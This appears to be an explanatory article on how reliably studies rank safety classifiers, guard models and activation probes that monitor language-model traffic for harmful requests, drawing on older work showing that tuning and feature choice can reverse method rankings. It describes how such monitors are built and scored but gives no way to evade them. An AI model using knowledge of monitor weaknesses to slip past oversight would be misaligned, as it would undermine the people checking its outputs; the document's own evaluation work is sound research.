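# Reproducibility of comparisons between harmful-output classifiers and activation probes

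## What safety classifiers and activation probes are, and how a comparison of them works

Companies that run large language models often use a second program, commonly called a safety classifier, to catch requests for things such as malware or a biological weapon, and replies that supply them. The classifier takes a piece of text and returns either a score for how harmful it is or a verdict of harmful or harmless. A detector is any system meant to catch such requests and replies, whatever its design, and a monitor is a detector that runs on the traffic of a deployed model.

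Papers about detectors mostly claim that a new detector beats older ones, or that it matches one that costs more to run. Developers rely on these claims when they choose a detector. The claims also depend on decisions that are not part of either method, such as which prompts went into the test and where someone drew the line between harmful and harmless.

### Four kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training one such model, Qwen3Guard, on more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes and adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force.

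A prompted classifier needs no training of its own. Someone gives a general language model a text and an instruction asking whether the text is harmful, and the model's answer is the classification. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 models to find requests for help with cyberattacks. They define a prompted classifier as the prompt together with the model, so changing the wording makes a new classifier even when the model stays the same.

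Guard models and prompted classifiers are both language-model classifiers, and they are costly to run because a second language model has to process every text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost.

An activation probe avoids most of that overhead because it is a small classifier trained on numbers the main model already computes while processing the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on only 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection that contrasts unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones. For instance, a question about killing a person has a harmless counterpart about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program.

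The text-only baseline is the crudest of the four, a simple classifier whose only input is the text. Tsatsos fitted the same type of classifier as his probe to weighted word counts instead of activations, and also to short runs of characters. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score gives no reason to think that the activations contributed anything. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) report scores of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone on toxicity and jailbreak detection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of the baseline and compared the strongest with their probe.

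### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Tsatsos used, each list holds 4,096 numbers. For a text of 100 tokens, a model of that width with 32 layers would produce 3,200 lists, or about 13 million numbers.

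A probe uses a tiny part of this. The researcher picks a layer, certain token positions, and a pooling rule, which combines the lists (or scores) for each token into one for the whole text. The rule might take the average, the maximum, or the last token's value. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe averages over all of them. These decisions about a detector's input are called its feature choice.

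With n numbers x₁ to xₙ in hand, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w₁ to wₙ and the offset b come from training. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability of harm. For example, if there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and an offset of −0.5, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p would be σ(0.6), or about 0.65.

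Training searches for weights that make −log(p) small on harmful examples and −log(1 − p) small on harmless ones. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new text. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights. The strength of that penalty is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, F1 and AUROC

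Most detectors give each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. The table shows invented scores from two detectors on the same ten texts.

| Text | True label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | harmful | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.70 | 0.45 |
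| 6 | harmless | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, detector A flags texts 1, 2, 3 and 5. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that a detector flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1 of 6, or 17%.

F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. For A that is 6 / (6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. F1 depends on the share of harmful texts in the test set as well as on the detector. With sixty harmless texts instead of six and the same hit and false-alarm rates, A would raise ten false alarms and its F1 would drop to 6 / 17, or 0.35.

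AUROC is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it needs no threshold. Four harmful and six harmless texts make 24 pairs. Under A, harmful texts 1 and 2 each score higher than all six harmless texts, text 3 scores higher than five, and text 4 scores higher than four. A therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

Detector B ranks only 18 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, because it gives text 4 the lowest score. By this measure A is the better detector. At a threshold of 0.5, though, B has the same hit rate as A and no false alarms, so its F1 is higher, at 0.86 against 0.75. At a threshold of 0.25, A leads again, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.60. A ranking reversal is a change in which method comes first, caused by something other than the methods themselves. In this example, changing either the metric or the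 threshold is enough to cause one.

The choice of metric matters most when false alarms must be rare. A monitor that flags one harmless request in ten is useless to a company with millions of users, yet much of the ordinary AUROC comes from false-alarm rates of 10% or higher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured the area under the curve only between false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

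### The steps of a comparison

Kramár and colleagues' study of cyberattack requests shows the usual order of work.

They began with labelled data in two classes. One contained attack requests, and the other contained ordinary traffic and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They divided the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among configurations, and a test set for measuring the chosen one, with no prompt in more than one set. Some test data, such as prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, had no counterpart in training. Testing on a dataset that contributed no training examples is called a held-out-source test, and it is usually harder than testing on new examples from a source used in training.

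Next, they chose the features, taking activations from one layer in the middle of the model and trying several pooling rules. Then they trained each type of probe 100 times with different seeds. The seed, a number that starts the computer's random generator, determined the probe's initial weights. They kept the run with the lowest error on the validation set for each type.

A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher tries before reporting the best one. The best of 100 runs on a dataset scores well partly by luck, so its score on that dataset is inflated. Researchers guard against this inflation, called selection bias, by choosing the configuration on validation data and measuring its performance on separate test data.

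Kramár and colleagues also used validation data to set the threshold. They chose the value that minimised a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on the security questions. The prompted classifiers didn't need this step because they return a verdict directly. The main comparison used one fixed prompt for these classifiers, and eight others, tried separately, brought no significant improvement.

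Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe that the team selected for further work, 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 6.18% for a plain linear probe with average pooling. The ranking depends partly on the weights. Another probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, which is also worse than Flash's, but it beats Flash by 9.4% to 10.3% when the nine underlying error rates are averaged equally. This isn't evidence that the probe is better, because its threshold was tuned for the original weights and the paper's error bars are wide.

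### What "A beats B" holds fixed

The result of all these steps is one number per method, and that number is a function of everything that went in:

score = S(method, features, hyperparameters, seed, training data, test data, threshold).

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model a benchmark score as a single draw from a random process that samples data, searches for hyperparameters, trains with some seed and tests on the remaining data. They point out that in recommender systems and two other fields, properly accounting for such factors, including tuning, changed which method looked better.

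"A beats B" then means that S is higher for A than for B (or lower, if S measures error) at one setting of the remaining inputs. Both methods can use the same test data, but other inputs, such as a probe's layer, have no equivalent in a text-only baseline. Each method therefore has its own settings, and the comparison depends on both. A probe with 32 candidate layers, three pooling rules, five penalty strengths and ten seeds has 4,800 possible scores on a single test set, and papers typically report one.

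The Qwen3Guard report gives its largest model an average F1 of 90.0 (out of 100) over seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, a rival guard model. Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The report states that the 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. If either mode is used for all seven, the average from the same table is about 86, below PolyGuard. The two smaller Qwen3Guard models also go from ahead of PolyGuard to behind it when the mode is fixed.

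The published average of 90.0 depends on choosing a mode for each benchmark after seeing the test scores. Choosing different modes is partly defensible, because the benchmarks define harm differently and a customer who knows their own policy could pick the mode that matches it. But the customer would have to pick it in advance. Numerical thresholds have the same problem, since a value that suits one dataset may not suit the next.

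### Three senses of reproducibility

Calling such a result reproducible can mean several things. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility and sorted them into eight topics. The largest topic, with about a fifth of the papers, was how to tell reliably which of two methods is better. Three questions matter for comparisons of detectors.

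Methods reproducibility means that the same code gives the same number. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) uses the term in this sense, taking it from earlier work by Goodman and others. Publishing the code, the data and the seed provides most of what is needed to achieve it.

Results reproducibility means that a fresh run gives a similar score. To test it, someone rebuilds the detector from its description, without the original seed, and checks whether the score falls within the expected spread. This is possible only if the original paper reported a spread, which takes more than one run to estimate.

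The main question here is whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices, meaning those a competent researcher could have defended before seeing the test results, such as a neighbouring layer, another public test set or a differently worded prompt. This is inferential reproducibility, which Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent define as being able to draw the same conclusion from a different experimental setup. A yes to either of the other questions does not settle this one, because code with a fixed seed can return the same numbers every time even if the ranking holds only for that seed. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent trained eight types of image classifier repeatedly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and the order of the eight varied greatly. The order was more stable on CIFAR100, a harder set of photographs, but nobody could have known that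 from a single run.

Rankings of current language models have the same weakness. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks eight models by how reproducible their output is, then redraws the test prompts at random 10,000 times and ranks the models again each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the usable redraws, but each of the four in the middle kept its place in only 27% to 48% of them.

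## Studies in which tuning and feature selection mattered more than the algorithm

Researchers who compared text classifiers had trouble with unstable rankings long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Around 2000, many of them wanted to know which type of learning algorithm suits language best. They usually ran two or more algorithms on the same data with the same features, mostly at default settings, and then attributed the winner's accuracy to something in its design. In 1996, for example, Raymond Mooney tested seven algorithms on identifying the sense of the word "line" in a sentence. He concluded that, among methods that learn explicit rules or trees, decision lists had an advantage because of how they order their rules.

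In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2002), Daelemans and Hoste argued that conclusions about which algorithm performs better are unreliable. They expected changes to an algorithm's hyperparameters and features to affect accuracy more than replacing the algorithm would.

### Two learners on eight language datasets

The study compared two programs that work in nearly opposite ways. TiMBL, a memory-based learner, stores every training example and labels a new item by a vote among the most similar stored examples. Ripper is a rule learner, which condenses the training examples into a list of if-then rules and uses those to label new items.

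In five of the eight datasets, which have 124 to 752 examples each, the task is to predict the sense of an ambiguous English word. Their features are mainly the three words on either side and their parts of speech. In a sixth, the task is to predict the suffix of a Dutch noun's diminutive form. In the last two, it is to predict the part of speech of English words, with known words in one dataset and unknown words in the other.

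Daelemans and Hoste ran each program under three conditions. The first used the default settings. The second tuned the hyperparameters, which in TiMBL include the similarity measure and the number of neighbours, and in Ripper the degree to which it simplifies its rules. The third combined tuning with forward feature selection, which starts with the single most useful feature and adds others one at a time until accuracy stops rising. They retuned the hyperparameters at every step. They measured accuracy, the share of correct labels, by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine.

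| Dataset | TiMBL, default | Ripper, default | TiMBL, tuned | Ripper, tuned | TiMBL, tuned with feature selection | Ripper, tuned with feature selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "line" | 20.19 | 21.77 | 27.31 | 22.58 | 38.59 | 33.87 |
| "little" | 62.81 | 73.17 | 76.55 | 74.63 | 80.50 | 79.02 |
| "make" | 42.17 | 46.94 | 54.13 | 49.47 | 58.25 | 53.19 |
| "then" | 68.47 | 67.43 | 73.70 | 69.31 | 77.89 | 72.65 |
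| "time" | 56.39 | 47.94 | 62.28 | 58.74 | 64.83 | 62.28 |
| Dutch diminutives | 96.02 | 96.25 | 97.82 | 97.34 | 97.87 | 97.57 |
| Parts of speech, unknown words | 76.30 | 76.09 | 82.22 | 78.06 | 82.22 | 78.06 |
| Parts of speech, known words | 93.02 | 93.11 | 95.23 | 93.91 | 96.46 | 94.45 |

On the "line" dataset, Ripper is 1.6 points more accurate than TiMBL at the default settings. Tuning adds 7.1 points to TiMBL's accuracy and only 0.8 to Ripper's, which puts TiMBL 4.7 points ahead. Feature selection then adds 11.3 points to both, so the gap stays the same. In total, TiMBL gains 18.4 points and Ripper 12.1, while the two programs are never more than 4.7 points apart. The dataset has only 124 examples, so Ripper's default lead amounts to about two examples and TiMBL's final lead to about six.

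The ranking of the two algorithms reverses after tuning on five of the eight datasets. With default settings, Ripper leads on "line", "little", "make", the diminutives and the known words, but after tuning TiMBL leads on all five. The largest reversal is on "little", where Ripper leads by 10.4 points before tuning and TiMBL leads by 1.9 points after it. On the diminutives and the known words, Ripper's default lead was only less than a quarter of a point.

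The table also supports the prediction about the size of the effects. In 14 of the 16 cases, a program's gain from its default to its fully optimised version is larger than the default gap between the two programs on the same dataset. The exceptions are Ripper on "little" and, by a hundredth of a point, TiMBL on "time".

### Why settings and features interact

Daelemans and Hoste found that the best hyperparameters with all features were not necessarily the best after feature selection, even on the same dataset. On every dataset, the best features for TiMBL could also differ from those for Ripper.

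The way the two programs work may explain this. TiMBL compares examples feature by feature, so an irrelevant feature makes some examples look more or less alike than they should. A researcher can limit the damage by giving that feature a low weight, letting more neighbours vote, or removing the feature. Removing it makes the other two remedies less necessary, and fewer neighbours may then work better. Ripper's rules use only features that helped during training, so an irrelevant feature probably harms Ripper less.

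Tuning first and selecting features afterwards can therefore miss the best combination, but trying every combination is rarely possible. A word-sense example in this study has 15 features, which make 32,767 possible subsets, and the listed hyperparameter values for TiMBL allow up to 400 settings for each subset. That gives up to about 13 million configurations for one program on one dataset.

The interaction also affects whether a feature is useful at all. Daelemans, Hoste and colleagues examined this a year later in *Combined Optimization of Feature Selection and Algorithm Parameters in Machine Learning*, using five other ambiguous words. They added keyword features, which record whether certain informative words occur near the ambiguous one. For the word "natural", the keywords lowered TiMBL's accuracy by 2.5 points at the default settings and raised it by 2.4 points after joint optimisation.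 The effect also changed from negative to positive for "bar" and "post", so someone who tested the keywords only at the default settings would have discarded them.

Using the same features for both methods, or the same values for settings they have in common, doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because those choices may suit only one method. Similarly, comparing activation probes from two layers at a single penalty strength may be unfair, because that strength may suit only one layer.

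### Scores from the folds that chose the winner

In their 2002 study, Daelemans and Hoste picked the best configurations on the same test folds they used for scoring. They considered this acceptable because they were interested only in how much the results vary. But selection bias inflates the optimised scores, not the default ones, so it exaggerates the difference that the study set out to measure.

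It may also have helped TiMBL more than Ripper, because the listed values allow up to 400 tuning settings for TiMBL and 72 for Ripper.

For the two part-of-speech tasks, Daelemans and Hoste took the configurations that had done best in cross-validation and tested them on 5,000 new examples from the same corpus.

| Held-out data | TiMBL | Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown words, default | 76.56 | 76.18 |
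| Unknown words, tuned | 81.60 | 78.48 |
| Unknown words, tuned with feature selection | 81.60 | 78.48 |
| Known words, default | 92.54 | 93.02 |
| Known words, tuned | 94.56 | 93.28 |
| Known words, tuned with feature selection | 95.46 | 93.20 |

The rankings are the same as in cross-validation, including the reversal on known words. On known words, TiMBL's gain falls only from 3.4 points to 2.9, while Ripper's falls from 1.3 to 0.2. Ripper's remaining gain is smaller than its half-point lead over TiMBL at the default settings, so for Ripper on this task the settings mattered less than the choice of program.

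The other six datasets had no such check. They include all the word-sense data, which showed the largest gains and had the most room for selection bias because it contained a few hundred examples.

Even taken at face value, the study's scores don't show that the two methods are equally good. After tuning, TiMBL is ahead on all eight datasets, and with feature selection its average lead is 3.2 points. With default settings, the average gap was 3.3 points, regardless of which program was ahead. Tuning therefore consistently changed which program was ahead but didn't bring them closer together. The study is good evidence against comparing untuned methods, but its results don't show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant.

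### The same programs on different data

TiMBL won every comparison in the earlier study, but not in the later one. In the later study, Daelemans and colleagues used the word "line" again, with a much larger collection of 4,149 examples, each labelled with one of six senses. About half of the examples have the sense "product", as in a line of cosmetics, so the team also drew a balanced sample with 349 examples of each sense.

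On the full collection, Ripper is ahead in every condition. With the surrounding words as features, it leads by 63.9% to 60.2% at the default settings and by 70.2% to 63.4% after tuning. On the balanced sample, TiMBL is ahead in every condition, by 59.1% to 40.4% at the default settings and by 66.4% to 61.2% after tuning. Tuning never changes the winner here, although it closes most of the gap on the balanced sample. The winner depends on how the examples were sampled. One likely reason is that Ripper assigns a default class to whatever its rules don't cover, which works well when half of the examples belong to one class.

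Ripper's 91.3% on the full collection, from joint optimisation with word features, looks doubtful. It is 21 points higher than the score from tuning alone, and it drops to 76.4% when part-of-speech features are also available, even though feature selection could have removed them. No other result shows this pattern, and the scores again come from the folds used to choose the configuration. Ripper's lead on the full collection doesn't depend on this figure.

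The team also tried five small datasets from outside language processing. On one that rates cars, TiMBL led by 94.0% to 87.0% at the default settings, but tuning put Ripper ahead by 98.4% to 96.9%. In the 2002 reversals, tuning had put TiMBL ahead, so it doesn't always favour TiMBL. On two other datasets, with 24 and 90 examples, tuning turned Ripper's default lead into an exact tie. TiMBL kept its lead on the remaining two.

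The paper's most useful numbers come from SENSEVAL, a word-sense identification competition with separate training and test sets. For five words, Daelemans and colleagues optimised TiMBL's features and hyperparameters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters the best configurations found so far. They then tested the optimised configurations on the competition's test data.

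| Word | Cross-validation, default | Cross-validation, optimised | Test set, default | Test set, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bar" | 44.8 | 66.9 | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| "channel" | 63.3 | 75.4 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| "develop" | 17.0 | 29.6 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| "natural" | 40.3 | 61.3 | 31.1 | 43.7 |
| "post" | 57.4 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 58.2 |

Optimisation raised accuracy by an average of 17.6 points in cross-validation but only 5.1 points on the test sets, so less than a third of the apparent gain carried over. Test accuracy rose for four of the five words, sometimes by a lot, but fell by 8.7 points for "develop". The test covers only TiMBL, so it can't show whether a ranking against Ripper would have held on the test sets.

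### Older baselines after retuning

The later studies in deep learning mostly examine a different kind of claim, that a new design beats an established baseline. Inventors usually spend weeks tuning their design but may copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retuned three designs for predicting the next word or character of a text. The oldest was the LSTM, from 1997, and the others were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, regularisation and a few other hyperparameters for each design, and needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives the results for Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower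 is better.

| Design | Best published perplexity at a similar size | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moves from last to first. It improves by 10.7 points, more than twice the 5.0 points that separated first from last in the published results. Melis and colleagues also retrained the best configurations with new seeds and estimated the resulting noise at about 0.4 points. They treat a difference of 1.0 as robust, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS qualifies.

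Unlike Daelemans and Hoste, they selected configurations on validation data and reported scores on a separate test set, so selection bias can't explain the reversal. They concede that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly.

On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, the ranking depends on which dataset was used to tune the LSTM. With 10 million adjustable weights, an LSTM with settings tuned for Penn Treebank has a perplexity of 83.2, behind the RHN at 79.5 and NAS at 75.9. An LSTM tuned on Wikitext-2 reaches 69.1. A researcher who reused the Penn Treebank settings for the LSTM and tuned only the newer designs would have ranked the LSTM last instead of first. On a third dataset, where the models predict characters instead of words, the tuned LSTM and RHN are level and NAS is slightly behind.

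Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. Their plain LSTM improved on the best earlier results by about 1 point on Penn Treebank and 0.1 on Wikitext-2. They used almost identical hyperparameters for both, so settings can sometimes carry over from one dataset to another.

In image generation, tuning affected whether there was a clear winner more than which design came first. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and a second to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version on each of four image collections, then retrained with the best setting using 50 different seeds. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance,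 a statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better.

No version had the best score on every dataset. WGAN GP had the best score on celebrity photographs, 30.0 against 38.9 for the runner-up, but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits, 20.3 against 6.7 for the leader. Lucic and colleagues also simulated smaller tuning budgets by resampling their 100 runs, and found that a worse version with a large budget can beat a better one with a small budget. They recommend comparing the distribution of best scores at a fixed budget rather than the single best score each version has reached.

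They also report no evidence that any version consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN, one of the original designs. Their table of best scores is less clear, because a version called WGAN has a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four collections. The difference is only 0.1 on the digits, which is too small to be meaningful, but it is 13.7 on the celebrity photographs, several times the spread between seeds. Tuning greatly reduced the differences between the seven versions but did not eliminate them.

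Detectors often have to work on data from sources that were not in their training data, a problem studied in research on domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, each containing data from several sources. The simplest algorithm, empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error on the training data and takes no special measures for new sources. When carefully implemented, it matched the best published methods on all seven datasets.

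Choosing hyperparameters for an unseen source is harder than ordinary tuning because the researcher has no validation data from that source. Different substitutes for that data can lead to different choices, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three selection criteria. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete unless its inventors also specify how to select its configuration. A probe intended for new kinds of attack seems to need the same specification, because the penalty strength that works best on familiar attacks may not work best on unfamiliar ones.

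### Where the choice of algorithm still mattered

The choice of algorithm mattered more in larger surveys of ordinary classifiers. In *Data-driven advice for applying machine learning to bioinformatics problems*, Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) tuned 13 algorithms on 165 datasets, using more than 5.5 million training runs. Clear differences between the algorithms remained after tuning. Gradient tree boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, had the best average rank, and three versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, had the worst. However, the lowest-ranked algorithm matched or beat the highest-ranked one on 9 datasets.

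Tuning typically raised an algorithm's accuracy by 3% to 5% over its default settings. Choosing the best algorithm for a dataset and tuning it improved on the average performance for that dataset by about 20%. These gains are measured from different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Olson and colleagues also didn't equalise the tuning budgets, and they report the same cross-validation scores that they used to select the winners. Both decisions favour algorithms with many hyperparameters, such as gradient tree boosting, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between those algorithms and naive Bayes.

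Competition data allow a cleaner test because the organisers withhold the test labels. In *MLBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran eight types of classifier from Microsoft's cloud service on problems from Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website. They tuned each type by cross-validation on the training data, and Kaggle scored the predictions.

In a contest to identify schizophrenia from brain scans, with 86 training examples, the AUROC of the eight tuned classifiers ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The best would have placed 3rd among 313 participants and the worst 281st. Across their datasets, Liu and colleagues found that performance fell more without a choice of classifier than without tuning. Tuning made a large difference to some classifiers, but a researcher who can pick the best of eight will usually find one that does well at its default settings.

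For several contests, Liu and colleagues ran the same eight classifiers on the raw features and again on features that a top competitor had designed. In a contest to predict which web pages would stay interesting for a long time, every classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.86 with the raw features and 0.88 or 0.89 with the designed ones. Changing the features therefore made more difference in this contest than changing the algorithm.

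The ranking of the classifiers also changed. The support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, was last of the eight on the raw features and tied for first on the designed ones. These rankings reflect AUROC differences of only about 0.01, but many papers claim superiority on margins that small. In another contest, about employees' access rights, better features reduced the range across classifiers from 0.09 to 0.02. Designed features didn't always help. In a contest about charity projects, one set lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.60 to 0.58.

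These results are compatible with the earlier ones if we consider how much the compared methods differ. Olson and colleagues compared naive Bayes with boosted trees, which can represent very different patterns, and tuning can't give a method an ability it lacks. Lucic and colleagues compared seven variations on one idea in the same network architecture, where the differences were small enough for tuning to make up for many of them. Two linear probes with different pooling rules are similar in this way, but a linear probe and a prompted language model are not. A small lead of one probe over another therefore needs more careful tuning to be credible than a large lead of a language model over a probe.

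### How often new methods win in their own papers

The studies so far rerun experiments. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) instead examines the claims made across a whole literature, that on methods that choose features by a statistical criterion before any classifier is trained. Part of the motivation was a 2022 finding that models made of decision trees outperformed deep networks designed for tabular data, even on the datasets from the papers that had introduced those networks.

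Ebiele and colleagues collected 28 studies from 1994 to 2025 and calculated a win rate for each, the share of datasets on which the newly proposed methods beat every baseline. The average win rate was 78%. Before 2010 it was 100%, and studies used an average of 3.4 datasets and 2.6 baselines. In the 2020s it was 68.5%, and studies used an average of 11 datasets and 7.7 baselines. A regression on the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods explained 33% of the variation in win rates.

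The decline may have causes other than early authors picking easy comparisons. A method that has to beat eight baselines will win less often than one that has to beat three, even if everyone is scrupulous, and Ebiele and colleagues note that improvements also become harder to find as a field matures. Their sample is also small and hand-picked. The figures are still a reason to discount a perfect record over two or three datasets, since nearly every early study in this literature had one.

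Only 6 of the 28 studies reported the simplest baseline for a feature-selection method, which is to use all the features. In those six studies, the new methods beat this baseline on 74% of the datasets on average, so Ebiele and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that most new methods can't beat it. The baseline was still harder to beat than the competitors the six studies chose, all of which the new methods beat on 85% of the datasets.

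## Which activations a probe reads

A probe's designer has far more features to choose from than Daelemans and Hoste did, and narrows them down by choosing a layer, token position and pooling rule. The layer determines how much the model has processed the text. The token position limits how much of the text the activations can reflect, because in most language models they depend only on that token and the ones before it. Some designers also transform the activations first, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, which converts them into a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero.

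### One sentence under six pooling rules

A linear probe can compute its weighted sum separately for each token t, giving a score zₜ = w·xₜ + b, where xₜ is the list of activations at that token. A score above 0 corresponds to an estimated probability of harm above 0.5.

If each word is one token, a probe might give the eight words of "The word ricin fits my crossword grid perfectly" scores of −1, −1, 4, 1, −2, −3, −2 and −1. These scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic because ricin is a poison and the model processes "ricin" before "crossword".

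| Pooling rule | Formula for a text of T tokens | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | z_T | −1.00 | harmless |
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_T) / T | −0.63 | harmless |
| Maximum | largest zₜ | 4.00 | harmful |
| Moving average, M = 3 | largest value of (zₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / M, with m = M | 1.33 | harmful |
| Softmax | Σ aₜzₜ, with aₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ) | 3.73 | harmful |
| Attention | Σ aₜzₜ, with aₜ = exp(mₜ) / Σ exp(mₛ) | −2.30 | harmless |

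In attention pooling, a second set of trained weights determines how much each token counts, through mₜ = v·xₜ + c. The score in the table assumes that mₜ is 3 for "crossword" and 0 for every other word. If mₜ were 3 for "ricin" instead, the score would be 2.63 and the verdict would be "harmful".

The example exaggerates the effect, because researchers normally retrain the weights for each rule. Training with maximum pooling would lower the score of "ricin" if the word often appeared in harmless texts.

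The term "maximum pooling" doesn't fully specify a probe, because the result also depends on whether the maximum is taken before or after the weights are applied. Averaging gives the same result in either order. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both weights are 1. Each token scores 2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the maximum in each dimension first gives (2, 2), which scores 4.

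### Last token or whole text

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pooling matters for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Its probes read the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer will be harmful. They are small neural networks, one per layer, with a final step that combines the layers.

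The team tested seven models with each of four kinds of training data, for 28 combinations. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts inside a question about their harmfulness | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| The same, with replies only | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Labelled texts as ordinary messages | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
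| The model's own reasoning and answers | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| All 28 combinations | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Reading the last token does worse than either alternative in every combination. It trails the maximum by anywhere from 10.5 points when the training data includes the model's own reasoning to 34.5 points when the data contains only replies. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that last-token scores change by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result depends on exactly which token the probe reads.

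The difference between the mean and the maximum is small and inconsistent. The maximum does better in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the first row of the table, it is 1 to 3 points better on five models and about 9 points worse on the two Gemma-4 models.

Whether the probes beat prompted classifiers also depends on pooling. Three language models that read the reasoning as text had average AUROCs of 76.6, 80.6 and 82.2. With the training data in the first row, a probe scores higher than all three if it uses the mean or the maximum, but lower than all three if it uses the last token.

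Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found the opposite result for prompts. Their detector, HERALD, reads the last token at every layer, and replacing it with the mean over all tokens lowers the average F1 by 2.1 to 2.6 points. One probable reason is that the last token of a prompt always comes just before the model's reply, and the activations there draw on the whole request. The last token of a long chain of reasoning may be just a formatting mark.

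However, the first token's F1 of about 80 in the same ablation looks wrong, because that token's activations can't reflect anything that comes after it.

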